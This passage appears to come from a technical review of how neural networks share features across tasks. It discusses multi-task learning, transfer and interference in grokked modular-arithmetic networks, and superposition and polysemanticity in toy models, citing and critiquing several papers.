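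The square-root discount can make even unrelated tasks share neurons. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak, 2024) proves this for networks whose input is a single number. The graph of such a network's output is a chain of straight lines, and each neuron adds one bend. Among networks that fit the data for several tasks, the one with the lowest weight penalty almost always joins neighbouring data points with straight lines; if the training answers are random numbers, exceptions have probability zero. The outputs for all the tasks then bend at the same data points, so one neuron can provide the bend at a given point for every task.

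In this result, the neuron computes how far the input lies beyond a certain point, and tasks with nothing else in common all use that quantity. The neuron would look like a mixture of unrelated features if we only listed the tasks that use it. The proof doesn't carry over directly to inputs with many dimensions, where the functions for different tasks can bend along different directions.

### More data for the common part

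The older explanation of why shared training helps is that related tasks pool their data. Researchers usually trace it to Rich Caruana's 1997 paper *Multitask Learning*. Nakhleh and colleagues summarise this tradition as holding that learning related tasks together helps a network find the features most useful for all of them. A feature that ten tasks need can be learned from the training examples of all ten, instead of from one task's examples alone.

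*The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe, 2026) quantifies the benefit of reuse for tasks whose inputs have *d* dimensions but whose answers depend on only *k* directions, which all the tasks share. For a new linear task with *m* examples, the prediction error is of order *d*/*m* if the learner starts from nothing and *k*/*m* if it already knows the shared directions accurately enough. With 1,000 input dimensions and 10 shared directions, the second error is about 100 times smaller.

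Pooling data from several tasks mainly helps with the directions they share, and the direction that the tasks use least is the hardest to learn. Cai and colleagues give the example of a collection in which every task but one depends on the same direction, and the last task depends on another. Their formula gives an error for the second direction that doesn't shrink as the number of tasks grows, as long as there are no more tasks than examples per task.

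### When two tasks conflict

Sharing causes trouble when the tasks need different changes to the same weights. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the gradients of the two tasks' losses with respect to the shared weights. A small training step for task 1 moves the weights by −*ηg*₁, where *η* is the step size, and changes the loss on task 2 by about

−*η* *g*₁·*g*₂

Practising task 1 also improves task 2 if the inner product *g*₁·*g*₂ is positive, but makes task 2 worse if it is negative, in which case the gradients conflict. In the head-start example, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions once *w* reaches the halfway point, which is why *w* stops there.

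A combined step can reduce the loss on both tasks even when their gradients conflict. Such a step changes the loss on task 1 by about −*η*(|*g*₁|² + *g*₁·*g*₂). That loss rises only if *g*₁·*g*₂ is less than −|*g*₁|², which can happen when task 2 has a much larger gradient.

Negative transfer is a lasting form of this problem, in which a task ends up with worse performance than it would have had without the other task. Conflict during training does not always lead to negative transfer, because another unit may come into use and remove the conflict. In the example, the second unit eventually removes it, and both errors fall to zero.

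### Reusing a unit or bringing in a spare

Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied when a network uses a spare unit instead of an old one. Their network learned two tasks in sequence, using the same two hidden units for both tasks but separate output weights for each. Each task needed only one hidden unit, so the network had room to learn the second task without disturbing the first.

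During the first task, one unit specialised and the other stayed almost inactive. Which unit the network used for the second task depended on the similarity between the directions the two tasks needed. When the directions were the same, the network reused the specialised unit. When they were perpendicular, it mostly used the spare one. When the similarity was intermediate, it used both and forgot more of the first task than in either other case. Lee and colleagues named the paper after Abraham Maslow's remark that a person whose only tool is a hammer is tempted to treat everything as a nail.

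The head-start calculation gives a reason for this pattern. The sideways pull on the old unit is its new output weight multiplied by the remaining error. If the cosine between the two directions is *c*, the pull reaches *c*√(1 − *c*²) when *w* is held fixed. The pull is zero when the directions are identical, because no error remains, and when they are perpendicular, because the output weight never grows. It is largest at a cosine of 0.71, or 45 degrees.

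In these experiments, training on the first task had stopped, so nothing counteracted changes to the old unit. Quirke and colleagues avoided this by keeping addition questions in the training data while their network learned to subtract. However, Lee and colleagues found that, at intermediate task similarity, mixing in old examples could work less well than penalising changes to important weights.

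Reuse also fails when the old feature has discarded something the new task needs. A component that outputs only the sum of two digits, for example, can't supply their difference. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) prove this in general in *Beyond Task Success* and show that performance on the old task doesn't reveal the problem. They trained pairs of image networks whose performance on their original task differed by an average of only 0.4 percentage points. One network in each pair had also learned to preserve distinctions that later tasks were expected to need. That network scored 17 points higher than the other on new tasks with few examples.

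Meng and colleagues froze the old network before testing it on new tasks. If the weights can change, training can restore a lost distinction as long as the information is still in the input. This may have happened in the adding heads when their network learned to subtract.

### One map for several geographic tasks

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) tested whether different tasks lead a network to the same representation. The seven tasks were questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, or whether the line between two cities crossed the line between two others. The network received a random identification number for each city, but never its coordinates. A network that learned where each city lies could use those positions for all seven tasks.

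Park trained small six-layer transformers on different sets of tasks about cities and compared their representations using centered kernel alignment. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when cities with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other. Networks trained on a single task developed quite different representations. For example, networks trained on the distance task arranged the cities in threads, while those trained on the angle task arranged them on a surface like a map. Networks trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, with scores of about 0.85 in the later layers, even when they had no task in common.

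In these networks, several tasks seem to use the same representation of a city's position. Park extracted each city's activations after a prompt that named the task, and changing the task had a negligible effect on them. This makes it unlikely that a network has a separate map for each task, a possibility that a high score between two networks doesn't rule out.

Networks trained only on the crossing task never learned it, but they did learn it when it was paired with any of the other six tasks. Park suggests that the network first builds the map for the companion task and then, later in the same training run, uses it for the crossing task. The experiment doesn't show directly which features the network reused.

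Similar training data could also make networks alike. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) held the data fixed by training two networks on the same pictures with different labels. For example, one network's labels gave the shape in each picture and the other's gave the digit. The more the labels overlapped, the more similar the representations became. But the labels also became more detailed as overlap increased, from about ten classes to 800, so overlap may not be the only cause.

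Sharing a map did not guarantee that the network would keep using it. Park took a network that had learned all seven tasks and trained it further on questions about 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic. After training on angle questions, the network could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but after training on distance questions, it could use them only for distances. Training on distance together with a second task often gave worse results than training on the second task alone, an effect called negative transfer.

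In the networks whose further training included distance questions, the new cities ended up off the shared map. A readout that recovered the positions of ordinary cities made errors nearly ten times as large on these as on new cities learned without the distance task. Among networks trained on a single task, those trained on distance had also formed the least typical representation. Park proposes that gradients from the distance task change parts of the activation space that the other tasks don't use. The cause is still unknown, but the result shows that two tasks can share a feature when the network answers questions even if training on them changes different weights.

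### Rare tasks and larger networks

Tasks also conflict when a network has too little room for all their features. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained linear networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 tasks, some common and some rare. Each task needed several features of decreasing importance, and the tasks shared no features. They prove that the best network of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the highest utility, defined as the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance to that task.

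Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and each task's features have importances of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying importance by the task's share of the data gives the first four features of the common task utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The most important feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore uses all of them for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. A network with room for five also learns the rare task's main feature.

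Huang and colleagues then tested how well networks retained a rare task by withholding it for up to 1,280 training steps at a time. Narrow networks learned a little each time the task appeared, then lost it as updates for the common tasks overwrote it. Wide networks kept what they had learned and built on it. They had enough capacity to learn the common tasks almost completely, after which the gradients for those tasks became small and interfered less with the rare one.

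The pattern also appeared in language models. The researchers trained models from the OLMo family, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on ordinary text with new tasks mixed in at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. These models' activations contained more of the features those tasks needed, and the gradients of different tasks interfered less with each other.

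The toy tasks had no features in common, so they could only compete. If two tasks needed the same feature, its utility would be the sum of its utilities for each. A rare task could then use a feature that the network had already learned for a common task, even in a narrow network. In the example above, the rare task would lose its main feature at width four if no other task used it, but would keep it if the common task used it too.

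Unrelated tasks have less need to share neurons in a larger network, but extra width doesn't remove the other reasons for sharing. Reusing a feature that already computes most of what a new task requires still reduces the error sooner than building a new one, and one neuron for both tasks still adds less to the penalty on weights than two would.

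## Which operations can share features: the case of modular arithmetic

An old feature helps a network learn a new task only if it already computes much of what that task needs. In modular arithmetic, researchers can work out mathematically what two operations have in common, then check whether trained networks use it. Modular addition is addition on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because counting starts again after 12. Researchers usually choose a clock with a prime number of hours, such as 97, and train a small network on some of the possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorises these pairs but often begins to answer new ones correctly only much later, a delay known as grokking.

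### Numbers as positions on a circle

The best-known example is the one-layer transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), which learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs of numbers. It needed about 10,000 passes through the training data before it could add the remaining pairs. By then it had learned to place each number on a circle and add two numbers by adding their angles.

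Such a network represents a number *a* by cos(*ωa*) and sin(*ωa*). Here *ω* = 2π*k*/*p*, where *p* is the number of hours and the frequency *k* is how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. As Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, the network combines these values into the cosine and sine of *ω*(*a* + *b*), then gives each candidate answer *c* a score of

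cos(*ω*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The score is 1 when *c* is correct and lower otherwise. But at frequency 1 on a 97-hour clock, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. Networks add up the scores at several frequencies because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores low at another.

Sines and cosines suit the task because they repeat, so a sum that reaches 97 starts again from 0 without any extra step. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how training arrives at them. Each hidden neuron starts with random weights, which contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the others, and weight decay later removes what is left of them. This outcome depends on the set-up, since *A Counterexample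 to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained on its own need not settle on one frequency. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) notes that the number embeddings of large language models also break down into sines and cosines.

### Why addition and subtraction can share parts

The cosine of a sum and the cosine of a difference use the same two products:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

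cos(*a* − *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* + sin *a* sin *b*

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 3 is at 90 degrees and 2 is at 60 degrees. The product of their cosines is 0 × 0.5 = 0, and the product of their sines is 1 × 0.866 = 0.866. Subtracting the second product from the first gives the cosine of the sum, −0.866, and adding them gives the cosine of the difference, 0.866.

A cosine alone doesn't settle the answer, since −0.866 fits both 5 o'clock and 7 o'clock. The network also needs the sine, which comes from two more products:

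sin(*a* ± *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* ± cos *a* sin *b*

In the example, these products are 0.5 and 0, so both sines are 0.5. The sum is at 5 o'clock and the difference is at 1 o'clock. Both operations can be computed from the same four products, with only two signs changed. The products are shared quantities, and the sum and difference are co-computed outputs.

In *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, Park, Kim and Kim (2024) prove that for any operation that behaves like addition, one function can turn each number into angles and another can turn the added angles back into a number. The reverse operation can use the same two functions but subtract the angles.

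Hidden neurons don't usually multiply two inputs directly, but they can get the same effect by adding waves and applying a nonlinear function. He and colleagues analyse neurons that square their input. If such a neuron receives the same wave from both numbers, with a shift *φ*, its activation is

(cos(*ωa* + *φ*) + cos(*ωb* + *φ*))² = [1 + cos(*ω*(*a* − *b*))] × [1 + cos(*ω*(*a* + *b*) + 2*φ*)]

So a neuron in a network that only adds already carries a signal about the difference. The shifts vary evenly from neuron to neuron, so the output layer can cancel the plain difference wave and keep the sum. But this signal isn't enough for subtraction, because cos(*ω*(*a* − *b*)) is the same for 3 − 2 and 2 − 3. To distinguish them, the neuron has to process the two numbers differently, as the adding heads did when Quirke's networks learned to subtract.

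### Multiplication needs a different circle

Multiplication also becomes addition of angles, but only after the numbers are reordered. For any prime *p*, there is a number *g* whose powers modulo *p* include every number from 1 to *p* − 1. The discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent of *g* that produces it, and multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms. On a 7-hour clock with *g* = 3, the positions are as follows:

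| Number | Angle for addition | Discrete logarithm | Angle for multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51° | 0 | 0° |
| 2 | 103° | 2 | 120° |
| 3 | 154° | 1 | 60° |
| 4 | 206° | 4 | 240° |
| 5 | 257° | 5 | 300° |
| 6 | 309° | 3 | 180° |

Multiplying 4 by 5 modulo 7 amounts to adding their logarithms, which are also 4 and 5. The sum is 9, which is 3 on a circle with six positions. The number with logarithm 3 is 6, which is the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. Zero has no logarithm, so a network has to handle it separately.

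Numbers that are neighbours on the addition circle are scattered around the multiplication circle, and vice versa. Modulo 97, when the numbers are put back in ordinary order, a cosine and sine pair from the multiplication circle has its power spread equally over all 48 frequencies that addition could use. Each frequency therefore accounts for only about 2% of the power. Consistent with this, Furuta and colleagues found that trained networks relied on a few frequencies for addition and for subtraction, but used all of them about equally for multiplication.

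### Moving parts from one operation to another

To test what addition, subtraction and multiplication have in common, Furuta and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on one operation modulo 97, froze part of it, and trained the rest on another. When they froze the embedding, the table of weights that turns each number into activations, an embedding learned on addition helped with subtraction, and vice versa. An embedding learned on either one hindered multiplication, and an embedding learned on multiplication hindered both. Networks could still learn all three operations with a frozen random embedding, so features learned for the wrong operation can be worse than random ones.

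The same pattern holds for 2*a* + *b*. A network trained from scratch needed half of all pairs to learn this task. A network with a frozen embedding from addition needed 30%, and one with a frozen embedding from multiplication never learned the task.

Freezing the rest of the network and training a new embedding and output layer gave nearly the opposite result. The frozen part from addition helped with multiplication, and vice versa. Furuta and colleagues point out that both operations give the same answer whichever number comes first. A more specific reason may be that once a new embedding has arranged the numbers on the multiplication circle by their discrete logarithms, the remaining step is to add angles.

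Frozen parts from addition didn't work for subtraction, and Furuta and colleagues suggest that the two operations use quite different algorithms. But a frozen part from subtraction didn't work for subtraction either. Since the test can fail even when the algorithm is the right one, it is weak evidence about whether addition and subtraction could share these parts.

A network with no frozen weights can change its old features as it learns a new operation. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on addition modulo 31 and then on a second operation. Learning subtraction took 640 passes through the data, compared with 1,410 for a new network. Training on addition first slowed the learning of multiplication, which took 1,800 passes, compared with 1,200 for a new network.

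The faster learning of subtraction relied mainly on spare neurons rather than on those already adding. About 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer were almost unused after the network learned addition. When Sager and colleagues removed them, addition was as accurate as before, but learning subtraction took 1,204 passes instead of 652. A new network also has plenty of unused neurons, so the addition circuit must have helped too, perhaps because its later layers could already work with the right frequencies.

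Existing neurons were more useful when the new task needed the same sum. Two such tasks, *a* + *b* + 7 and a similar one, only require relabelling the answers, and networks learned them 2.3 to 6.6 times faster than from scratch. In these networks, two operations that use the same frequencies don't necessarily use the same hidden neurons.

### Learning several operations at once

Furuta and colleagues also trained one network jointly on addition, subtraction and multiplication, with an input token indicating the operation. It learned all three, but needed more than the 30% of pairs that had been enough for each operation alone. Multiplication improved most slowly. The output scores for addition and subtraction had the same pattern of frequencies, whereas the patterns had differed in networks trained on each operation separately. This is fairly direct evidence that joint training makes their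 representations more similar.

Some mixtures made a hard task learnable. A network trained on 30% of the pairs failed to learn *a*² + *ab* + *b*² alone, but succeeded when it also learned *a*² + *b*² and (*a* + *b*)². The hard expression is the average of the two easier ones, so the network could compute it by averaging their results, though the experiment doesn't show that it did. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025) reports a related effect with lists of digits. Number embeddings had visible structure in networks that learned sums modulo 10 along with operations such as the maximum or median, but not in networks that learned only the sums.

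Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, gives the most detailed account of joint training. The networks were two-layer transformers with about 315,000 parameters. They learned *x* + *y*, *xy* and *x*² + *y*² modulo 97 from half of the 9,409 pairs, with a separate output layer, or head, for each task. Xu used six levels of weight decay and three random seeds. Without weight decay, the networks never generalised. With the strongest weight decay, they reached 90% accuracy on new pairs after the following numbers of training steps:

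| Seed | *xy* | *x*² + *y*² | *x* + *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 17,900 | 24,800 | 30,500 |
| 137 | 15,700 | 17,500 | 19,000 |
| 2024 | 12,300 | 13,000 | 13,900 |

Xu attributes this order to *x*² + *y*² having more in common with multiplication than addition does. Differences in difficulty don't explain it, because Xu's networks took about 2,500 to 3,100 steps to learn either addition or multiplication alone, and slightly fewer to learn *x*² + *y*². Difficulty could produce an order in other networks, since *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that networks learn multiplication modulo 97 faster than addition even when they learn each alone. Learning the tasks jointly took Xu's networks several times as many steps as learning any one of them.

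The order is less regular with weaker weight decay. At two of the lower settings, addition came before *x*² + *y*² in four of six runs. In Furuta and colleagues' experiment, multiplication came last rather than first. The other tasks in the mixture may explain the difference. Addition and subtraction have similar embeddings, and Furuta and colleagues report that multiplication and *x*² + *y*² do too. In each mixture, the task unlike the others was the slowest, as one would expect if the two similar tasks shaped the embedding first.

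Xu also compared the tasks' gradients in a network that learned only addition and multiplication. With the strongest weight decay, the gradients of two batches from the same task had a cosine similarity of 0.77 to 0.84. For batches from different tasks it was 0.24 to 0.38, so a training step for one operation tended to help the other a little. With half as much weight decay, the similarity between tasks ranged from −0.17 to 0.18, and this benefit disappeared.

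The heads' weights were nearly perpendicular. In the three-task networks, every pair had a cosine within about 0.01 of zero. This is weak evidence for Xu's interpretation that the network keeps the tasks geometrically separate. Each head has 12,416 weights, and two random lists of that length typically have a cosine of about 0.009. Two heads can also be perpendicular while using the same features, if they connect those features to the 97 answers in different patterns.

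### Does one task reuse addition's frequency?

Xu presents evidence for reuse in a second paper on these tasks, *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026). Xu took 20 consecutive training updates to the attention weights and found the directions in which the weights moved most. The few leading directions that stand out from the rest form the spectral edge.

To see what a direction does, Xu moved the weights slightly along it and measured how much the activations changed for each pair of inputs. For addition, Xu averaged these changes over all pairs with the same sum and split the resulting 97 values into waves of different frequencies. The concentration at a frequency is its share of the total power, which would be about 0.02 if all frequencies were equally strong. In a network trained only on addition, the three leading directions all peaked at frequency 25 or 26,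 with concentrations of up to 0.40. For multiplication, the first direction had a concentration of 0.05 when Xu grouped the pairs in the ordinary way and 0.32 with discrete logarithms.

Xu concludes that a network trained jointly on all three tasks partly reuses addition's pattern to compute *x*² + *y*². In a network trained only on *x*² + *y*², the strongest frequency was 17, and the concentration at frequency 26 was 0.09. With joint training, the concentration at 26 rose to 0.20, and 26 became the strongest frequency.

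Common interpretability tools missed the patterns at the spectral edge. Head attribution looks for an attention head that accounts for most of a direction, but each direction was spread almost evenly over all eight heads. Xu also trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The leading directions had no more of these features in common than random directions did. Both tools show which parts of the network change, but the pattern is in which inputs the change affects. However, other researchers had already found the waves themselves in the weights and activations of trained networks.

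The evidence for reuse is much weaker than the evidence for the waves. Xu defines both the weight directions and the activations as belonging to the part of the network that all three tasks share. Training on addition also changes that part, so an addition wave could appear there even if the head for *x*² + *y*² did not use it.

Xu also doesn't specify whether this comparison groups the pairs by *x* + *y* or by *x*² + *y*², so it is unclear what the wave at frequency 26 represents in the joint network. If the comparison uses *x* + *y*, the wave represents the quantity that addition uses. If it uses *x*² + *y*², the more natural explanation is that the network squares each number and then adds the squares with the same angle-adding step it uses for ordinary addition. Both would be reuse, but in the first case the two tasks would share a quantity, and in the second they would share a component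 that receives different inputs.

The comparison appears to use a single seed. Since the starting weights help determine which frequency becomes dominant, a better test would use many seeds and check whether *x*² + *y*² uses the same frequency as addition in each run.

Xu offers further support from the identity *x*² + *y*² = (*x* + *y*)² − 2*xy*, since a network could use it to compute *x*² + *y*² by combining addition and multiplication. Waves for these two operations explained only 4% of the variance in how the activations changed for *x*² + *y*². Including products of the two kinds of wave raised this to 16%. Xu considers this gain specific to the composite task, but the same products raised the explained variance by about 10 percentage points for addition and for multiplication, which don't need them. Most of the gain may therefore come from fitting the data with more variables.

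### Which task learned first?

If *x*² + *y*² inherited a feature from addition, addition should have developed it first, but Xu's two papers give different orders for a network trained on the three tasks. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* reports 17,900 steps for multiplication, 24,800 for *x*² + *y*² and 30,500 for addition. The spectral-edge paper reports the same three numbers, but for addition, multiplication and *x*² + *y*², respectively.

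The first version is more likely to be right, because that paper labels each step by task in several places and finds the same order in two other seeds. If so, *x*² + *y*² generalised about 5,700 steps before addition did, so it can't have reused a finished addition circuit. The wave could still have formed first for addition, since these circuits begin to form before accuracy on new pairs rises. But it could equally have formed first for *x*² + *y*², or for both tasks together. It is safer to say that the two tasks may share a frequency than that one reused the other's.

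### Separate subspaces or shared patterns

Xu's papers describe the trained networks in two ways that are hard to reconcile. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* says in one place that the tasks occupy non-overlapping subspaces, and in another that their algorithms use overlapping directions in the weights.

*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2025) provides the best evidence for separation. It covers the same three tasks and networks with up to 2.2 million parameters. For each task, Xu found the ten weight directions along which that task's gradients varied most and removed them from the trained network. Removing addition's directions lowered its accuracy by 10 to 35 percentage points but changed the other tasks' accuracy by less than one point, so addition depends on some weight directions that the other tasks don't. However, the network usually still answered most addition questions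 correctly, so much of the adding circuit remained, and this test can't show whether the other tasks use it.

Other results in the same paper point to extensive sharing. Every major weight matrix contributed to all three tasks. When Xu removed any one of the three main directions in which the weights had moved over all of training, all three tasks failed. These results show that the tasks depend on common weights, but not that they use the same features.

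The two descriptions are compatible if the tasks share most of the network's machinery and each adds some directions of its own. Whether *x*² + *y*² uses addition's wave is a narrower question that needs an intervention. One could remove the frequency-26 wave in *x* + *y* from the shared activations and see whether accuracy on *x*² + *y*² falls more than it does after removing a wave of equal size at another frequency. Xu proposes a different experiment, training a network on *x*² + *y*² with only addition or only multiplication, to find out which is responsible for the pattern.

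## How unrelated features end up in one neuron

Features with nothing in common can also end up in the same neuron, for two main reasons. The network may have too few neurons for each feature to have its own. Or two features may by chance share a neuron at the start of training and never separate, even though other neurons are free.

### Two features in one dimension

Suppose a layer has one dimension and the network must represent two unrelated features, *f*₁ and *f*₂. Each is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. Shi and colleagues compare two ways of using the dimension.

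The network could store only *f*₁ and always read *f*₂ as 0. This gives an error of 1 whenever *f*₂ is present, so the expected squared error is *p*. It could instead store both features with opposite signs, as *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, and read them back as ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). This second arrangement works as follows when *p* = 0.05.

| Features present | Probability | Stored value | Readings of *f*₁ and *f*₂ | Squared error |
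|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| *f*₁ only | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| *f*₂ only | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 |

Errors occur only when an input has both features, so the expected error is 2*p*² = 0.005, a tenth of the 0.05 from storing only one feature. Reading the feature that isn't stored as its average value instead of 0 lowers the 0.05 only to *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.0475.

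The scheme depends on the ReLU. A linear reading of *f*₁ that gives 1 when *h* is 1 and 0 when *h* is 0 must give −1 when *h* is −1, even though *f*₁ is absent then. The best linear reading leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. Its total error is *p*(1 − *p*), the same as the network would get by storing one feature and guessing the average of the other. Elhage and colleagues note that linear networks of any size never benefit from storing more features than they have dimensions.

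### Own dimension, shared dimension or none

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list through a ReLU. Each feature was either zero or a random value between 0 and 1, and an importance weight determined how much errors on it counted. Networks with two dimensions for five features stored only the two most important, in perpendicular directions, if the features were always active. When the features were zero often enough, the networks stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

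The researchers trained networks to store two features in one dimension, varying how rare the features were and how important the second one was. Each network stored only the first feature, only the second, or both with opposite signs. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp.

For features that are either 0 or 1, the boundaries are easy to calculate. Let errors on *f*₁ count once and errors on *f*₂ count *a* times. Dropping *f*₂ then costs *ap*, dropping *f*₁ costs *p*, and storing both costs (1 + *a*)*p*². The cheapest choice depends on *a* and *p*:

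| Probability of each feature | Drop *f*₂ | Store both | Drop *f*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | *a* below 0.053 | *a* from 0.053 to 19 | *a* above 19 |
| 0.2 | *a* below 0.25 | *a* from 0.25 to 4 | *a* above 4 |
| 0.5 | *a* below 1 | never better | *a* above 1 |

Two rare features can share a dimension even when one is ten times as important as the other, but sharing has no benefit when both are common.

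A hidden neuron with a ReLU can't output a negative number, so it can't represent one feature with positive values and another with negative values. Features can still share it in other ways. For each level of sparsity, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five of these neurons, then examined the network with the lowest loss. When features were common, some neurons were monosemantic, each representing a single feature. When each feature was active on 5% to 8% of inputs, the network stored eight features and every neuron was polysemantic. At 4% or less, each feature corresponded to a different pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so each neuron served four features.

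*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) studied somewhat different networks. Their neurons became more polysemantic as features became more frequent, until almost no monosemantic neurons were left, so rarer features do not always lead to more mixing.

### How much of a dimension a feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure sharing by the fraction of a dimension that each feature takes up, which they call its capacity. If *w*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, scaled by how strongly the network stores it, the feature's capacity is

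*C*ᵢ = (*w*ᵢ·*w*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including *i* itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two equally strong features with opposite signs each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three features at 120 degrees to one another each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, so their capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions in their plane. The capacities in a layer add up to at most its number of dimensions.

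Capacity measures how much feature directions overlap. Perpendicular features don't overlap, so capacity does not detect neurons that are polysemantic only because such features don't line up with individual neurons.

Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a fixed total divided among features. At the lowest loss, giving slightly more capacity to any feature that shares a dimension would reduce the loss by the same amount. A feature gets a dimension to itself if, even with that full dimension, more capacity would reduce the loss by more than this amount. It gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less.

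Sharing also requires diminishing returns, meaning that the first half of a dimension is worth more to a feature than the second. Scherlis and colleagues studied when this happens in a network that must add up the squares of many features, weighted by importance, using fewer squaring neurons than there are features. Whether returns diminish depends on the features' kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a feature's value after scaling it to have mean zero and variance one. The best network gives each feature a whole dimension or nothing if the kurtosis is 3 or less, but lets features of medium importance share dimensions if it is higher.

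For a feature that is usually zero and otherwise equally likely to be *c* or −*c*, the kurtosis is one divided by the probability that it is active. Such features can share a dimension only if they are active less than a third of the time. If they are active 5% of the time, their kurtosis is 20, and the paper's formula implies that they share a dimension when their importance is between 2/19 (about 11%) and 100% of a cut-off. More important features get their own dimension, and less important ones are not represented. Rarity makes sharing possible because the penalty for representing a feature too weakly grows with kurtosis, while the penalty for interference stays the same.

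### Storing features and computing with them

The number of features that fit into a layer depends mostly on how many are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies when a ReLU readout can identify exactly which features are active. If a layer has *d* neurons and *n* features that turn on at random, the readout can do this with high probability for up to about *d*/log *n* active features. If it has to work for every possible combination of active features, the limit is about √*d*. With 4,096 neurons and a million features, these expressions come to about 300 and 64, though the theorems don't specify the constant factors.

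A network of a given width can store far more features than it can compute. Shi and colleagues review a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit about networks that receive a list of true-or-false features and compute whether both members of certain pairs are true. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width *m* if only a few are active at once, so doubling the width roughly squares the number. But the number of pairs that a network of fixed depth can compute grows no faster than about *m*²/log *m*, so doubling the width multiplies that number by less than four.

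The second limit comes from counting weights. A layer with *m* inputs and *m* outputs has *m*² weights, which have a finite number of possible settings when their precision is limited. Each different list of pairs requires a different setting. The limit therefore applies to a design that must be able to learn any list of pairs, and a particular list might need only a smaller network.

It is also unclear when training produces networks that compute with shared neurons. Elhage and colleagues found such neurons in networks trained to compute the absolute values of rare features. But Shi and colleagues recount how later evidence from a similar task came into question. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it was computing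 more functions than it had neurons. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues showed that the training target also included a mixture of the features. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained networks without the mixture. With the usual squared error, the networks handled half the features and dropped the other half. With a fourth-power error, they handled all 100, with each feature spread over five to seven neurons and each neuron serving ten to twelve features. The fourth-power error favours many small errors over a few large ones. Four errors of 0.5 add up to the same total as one error of 1 when squared, but only a quarter as much when raised to the fourth power.

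When neurons are scarce, a network can therefore drop features instead of mixing them, depending on the task and on how training measures errors. If sharing neurons makes computation worse, there should also be less mixing in the hidden neurons of an MLP layer, where a network computes new features, than in the residual stream, which carries features between layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons in language models are as sparse a set of features as those sparse autoencoders produce, which fits this expectation.

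### Sharing by accident

A network can represent two features with the same neuron even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity and trace it to the random weights at the start of training.

*Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report on the same work, explains the mechanism using a network that must reproduce *n* features through *m* hidden units, with *m* at least as large as *n*. Each training input contains exactly one feature. A penalty on the absolute values of the activations pushes the network toward using few units for each feature.

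At first, every feature has a small random weight to every unit. Training increases each weight in proportion to its current size, while the penalty reduces all of them by the same fixed amount, so weights above a threshold grow and those below it shrink. The threshold rises as the feature's total strength approaches 1, which removes more of the weaker weights until only one is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

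Two features have their largest starting weight on the same unit with probability 1/*m*. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature produces a false reading of the other, and training reduces the weights until the unit stops representing at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the false readings, as in the example with *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. The error is then zero, so training doesn't separate the features.

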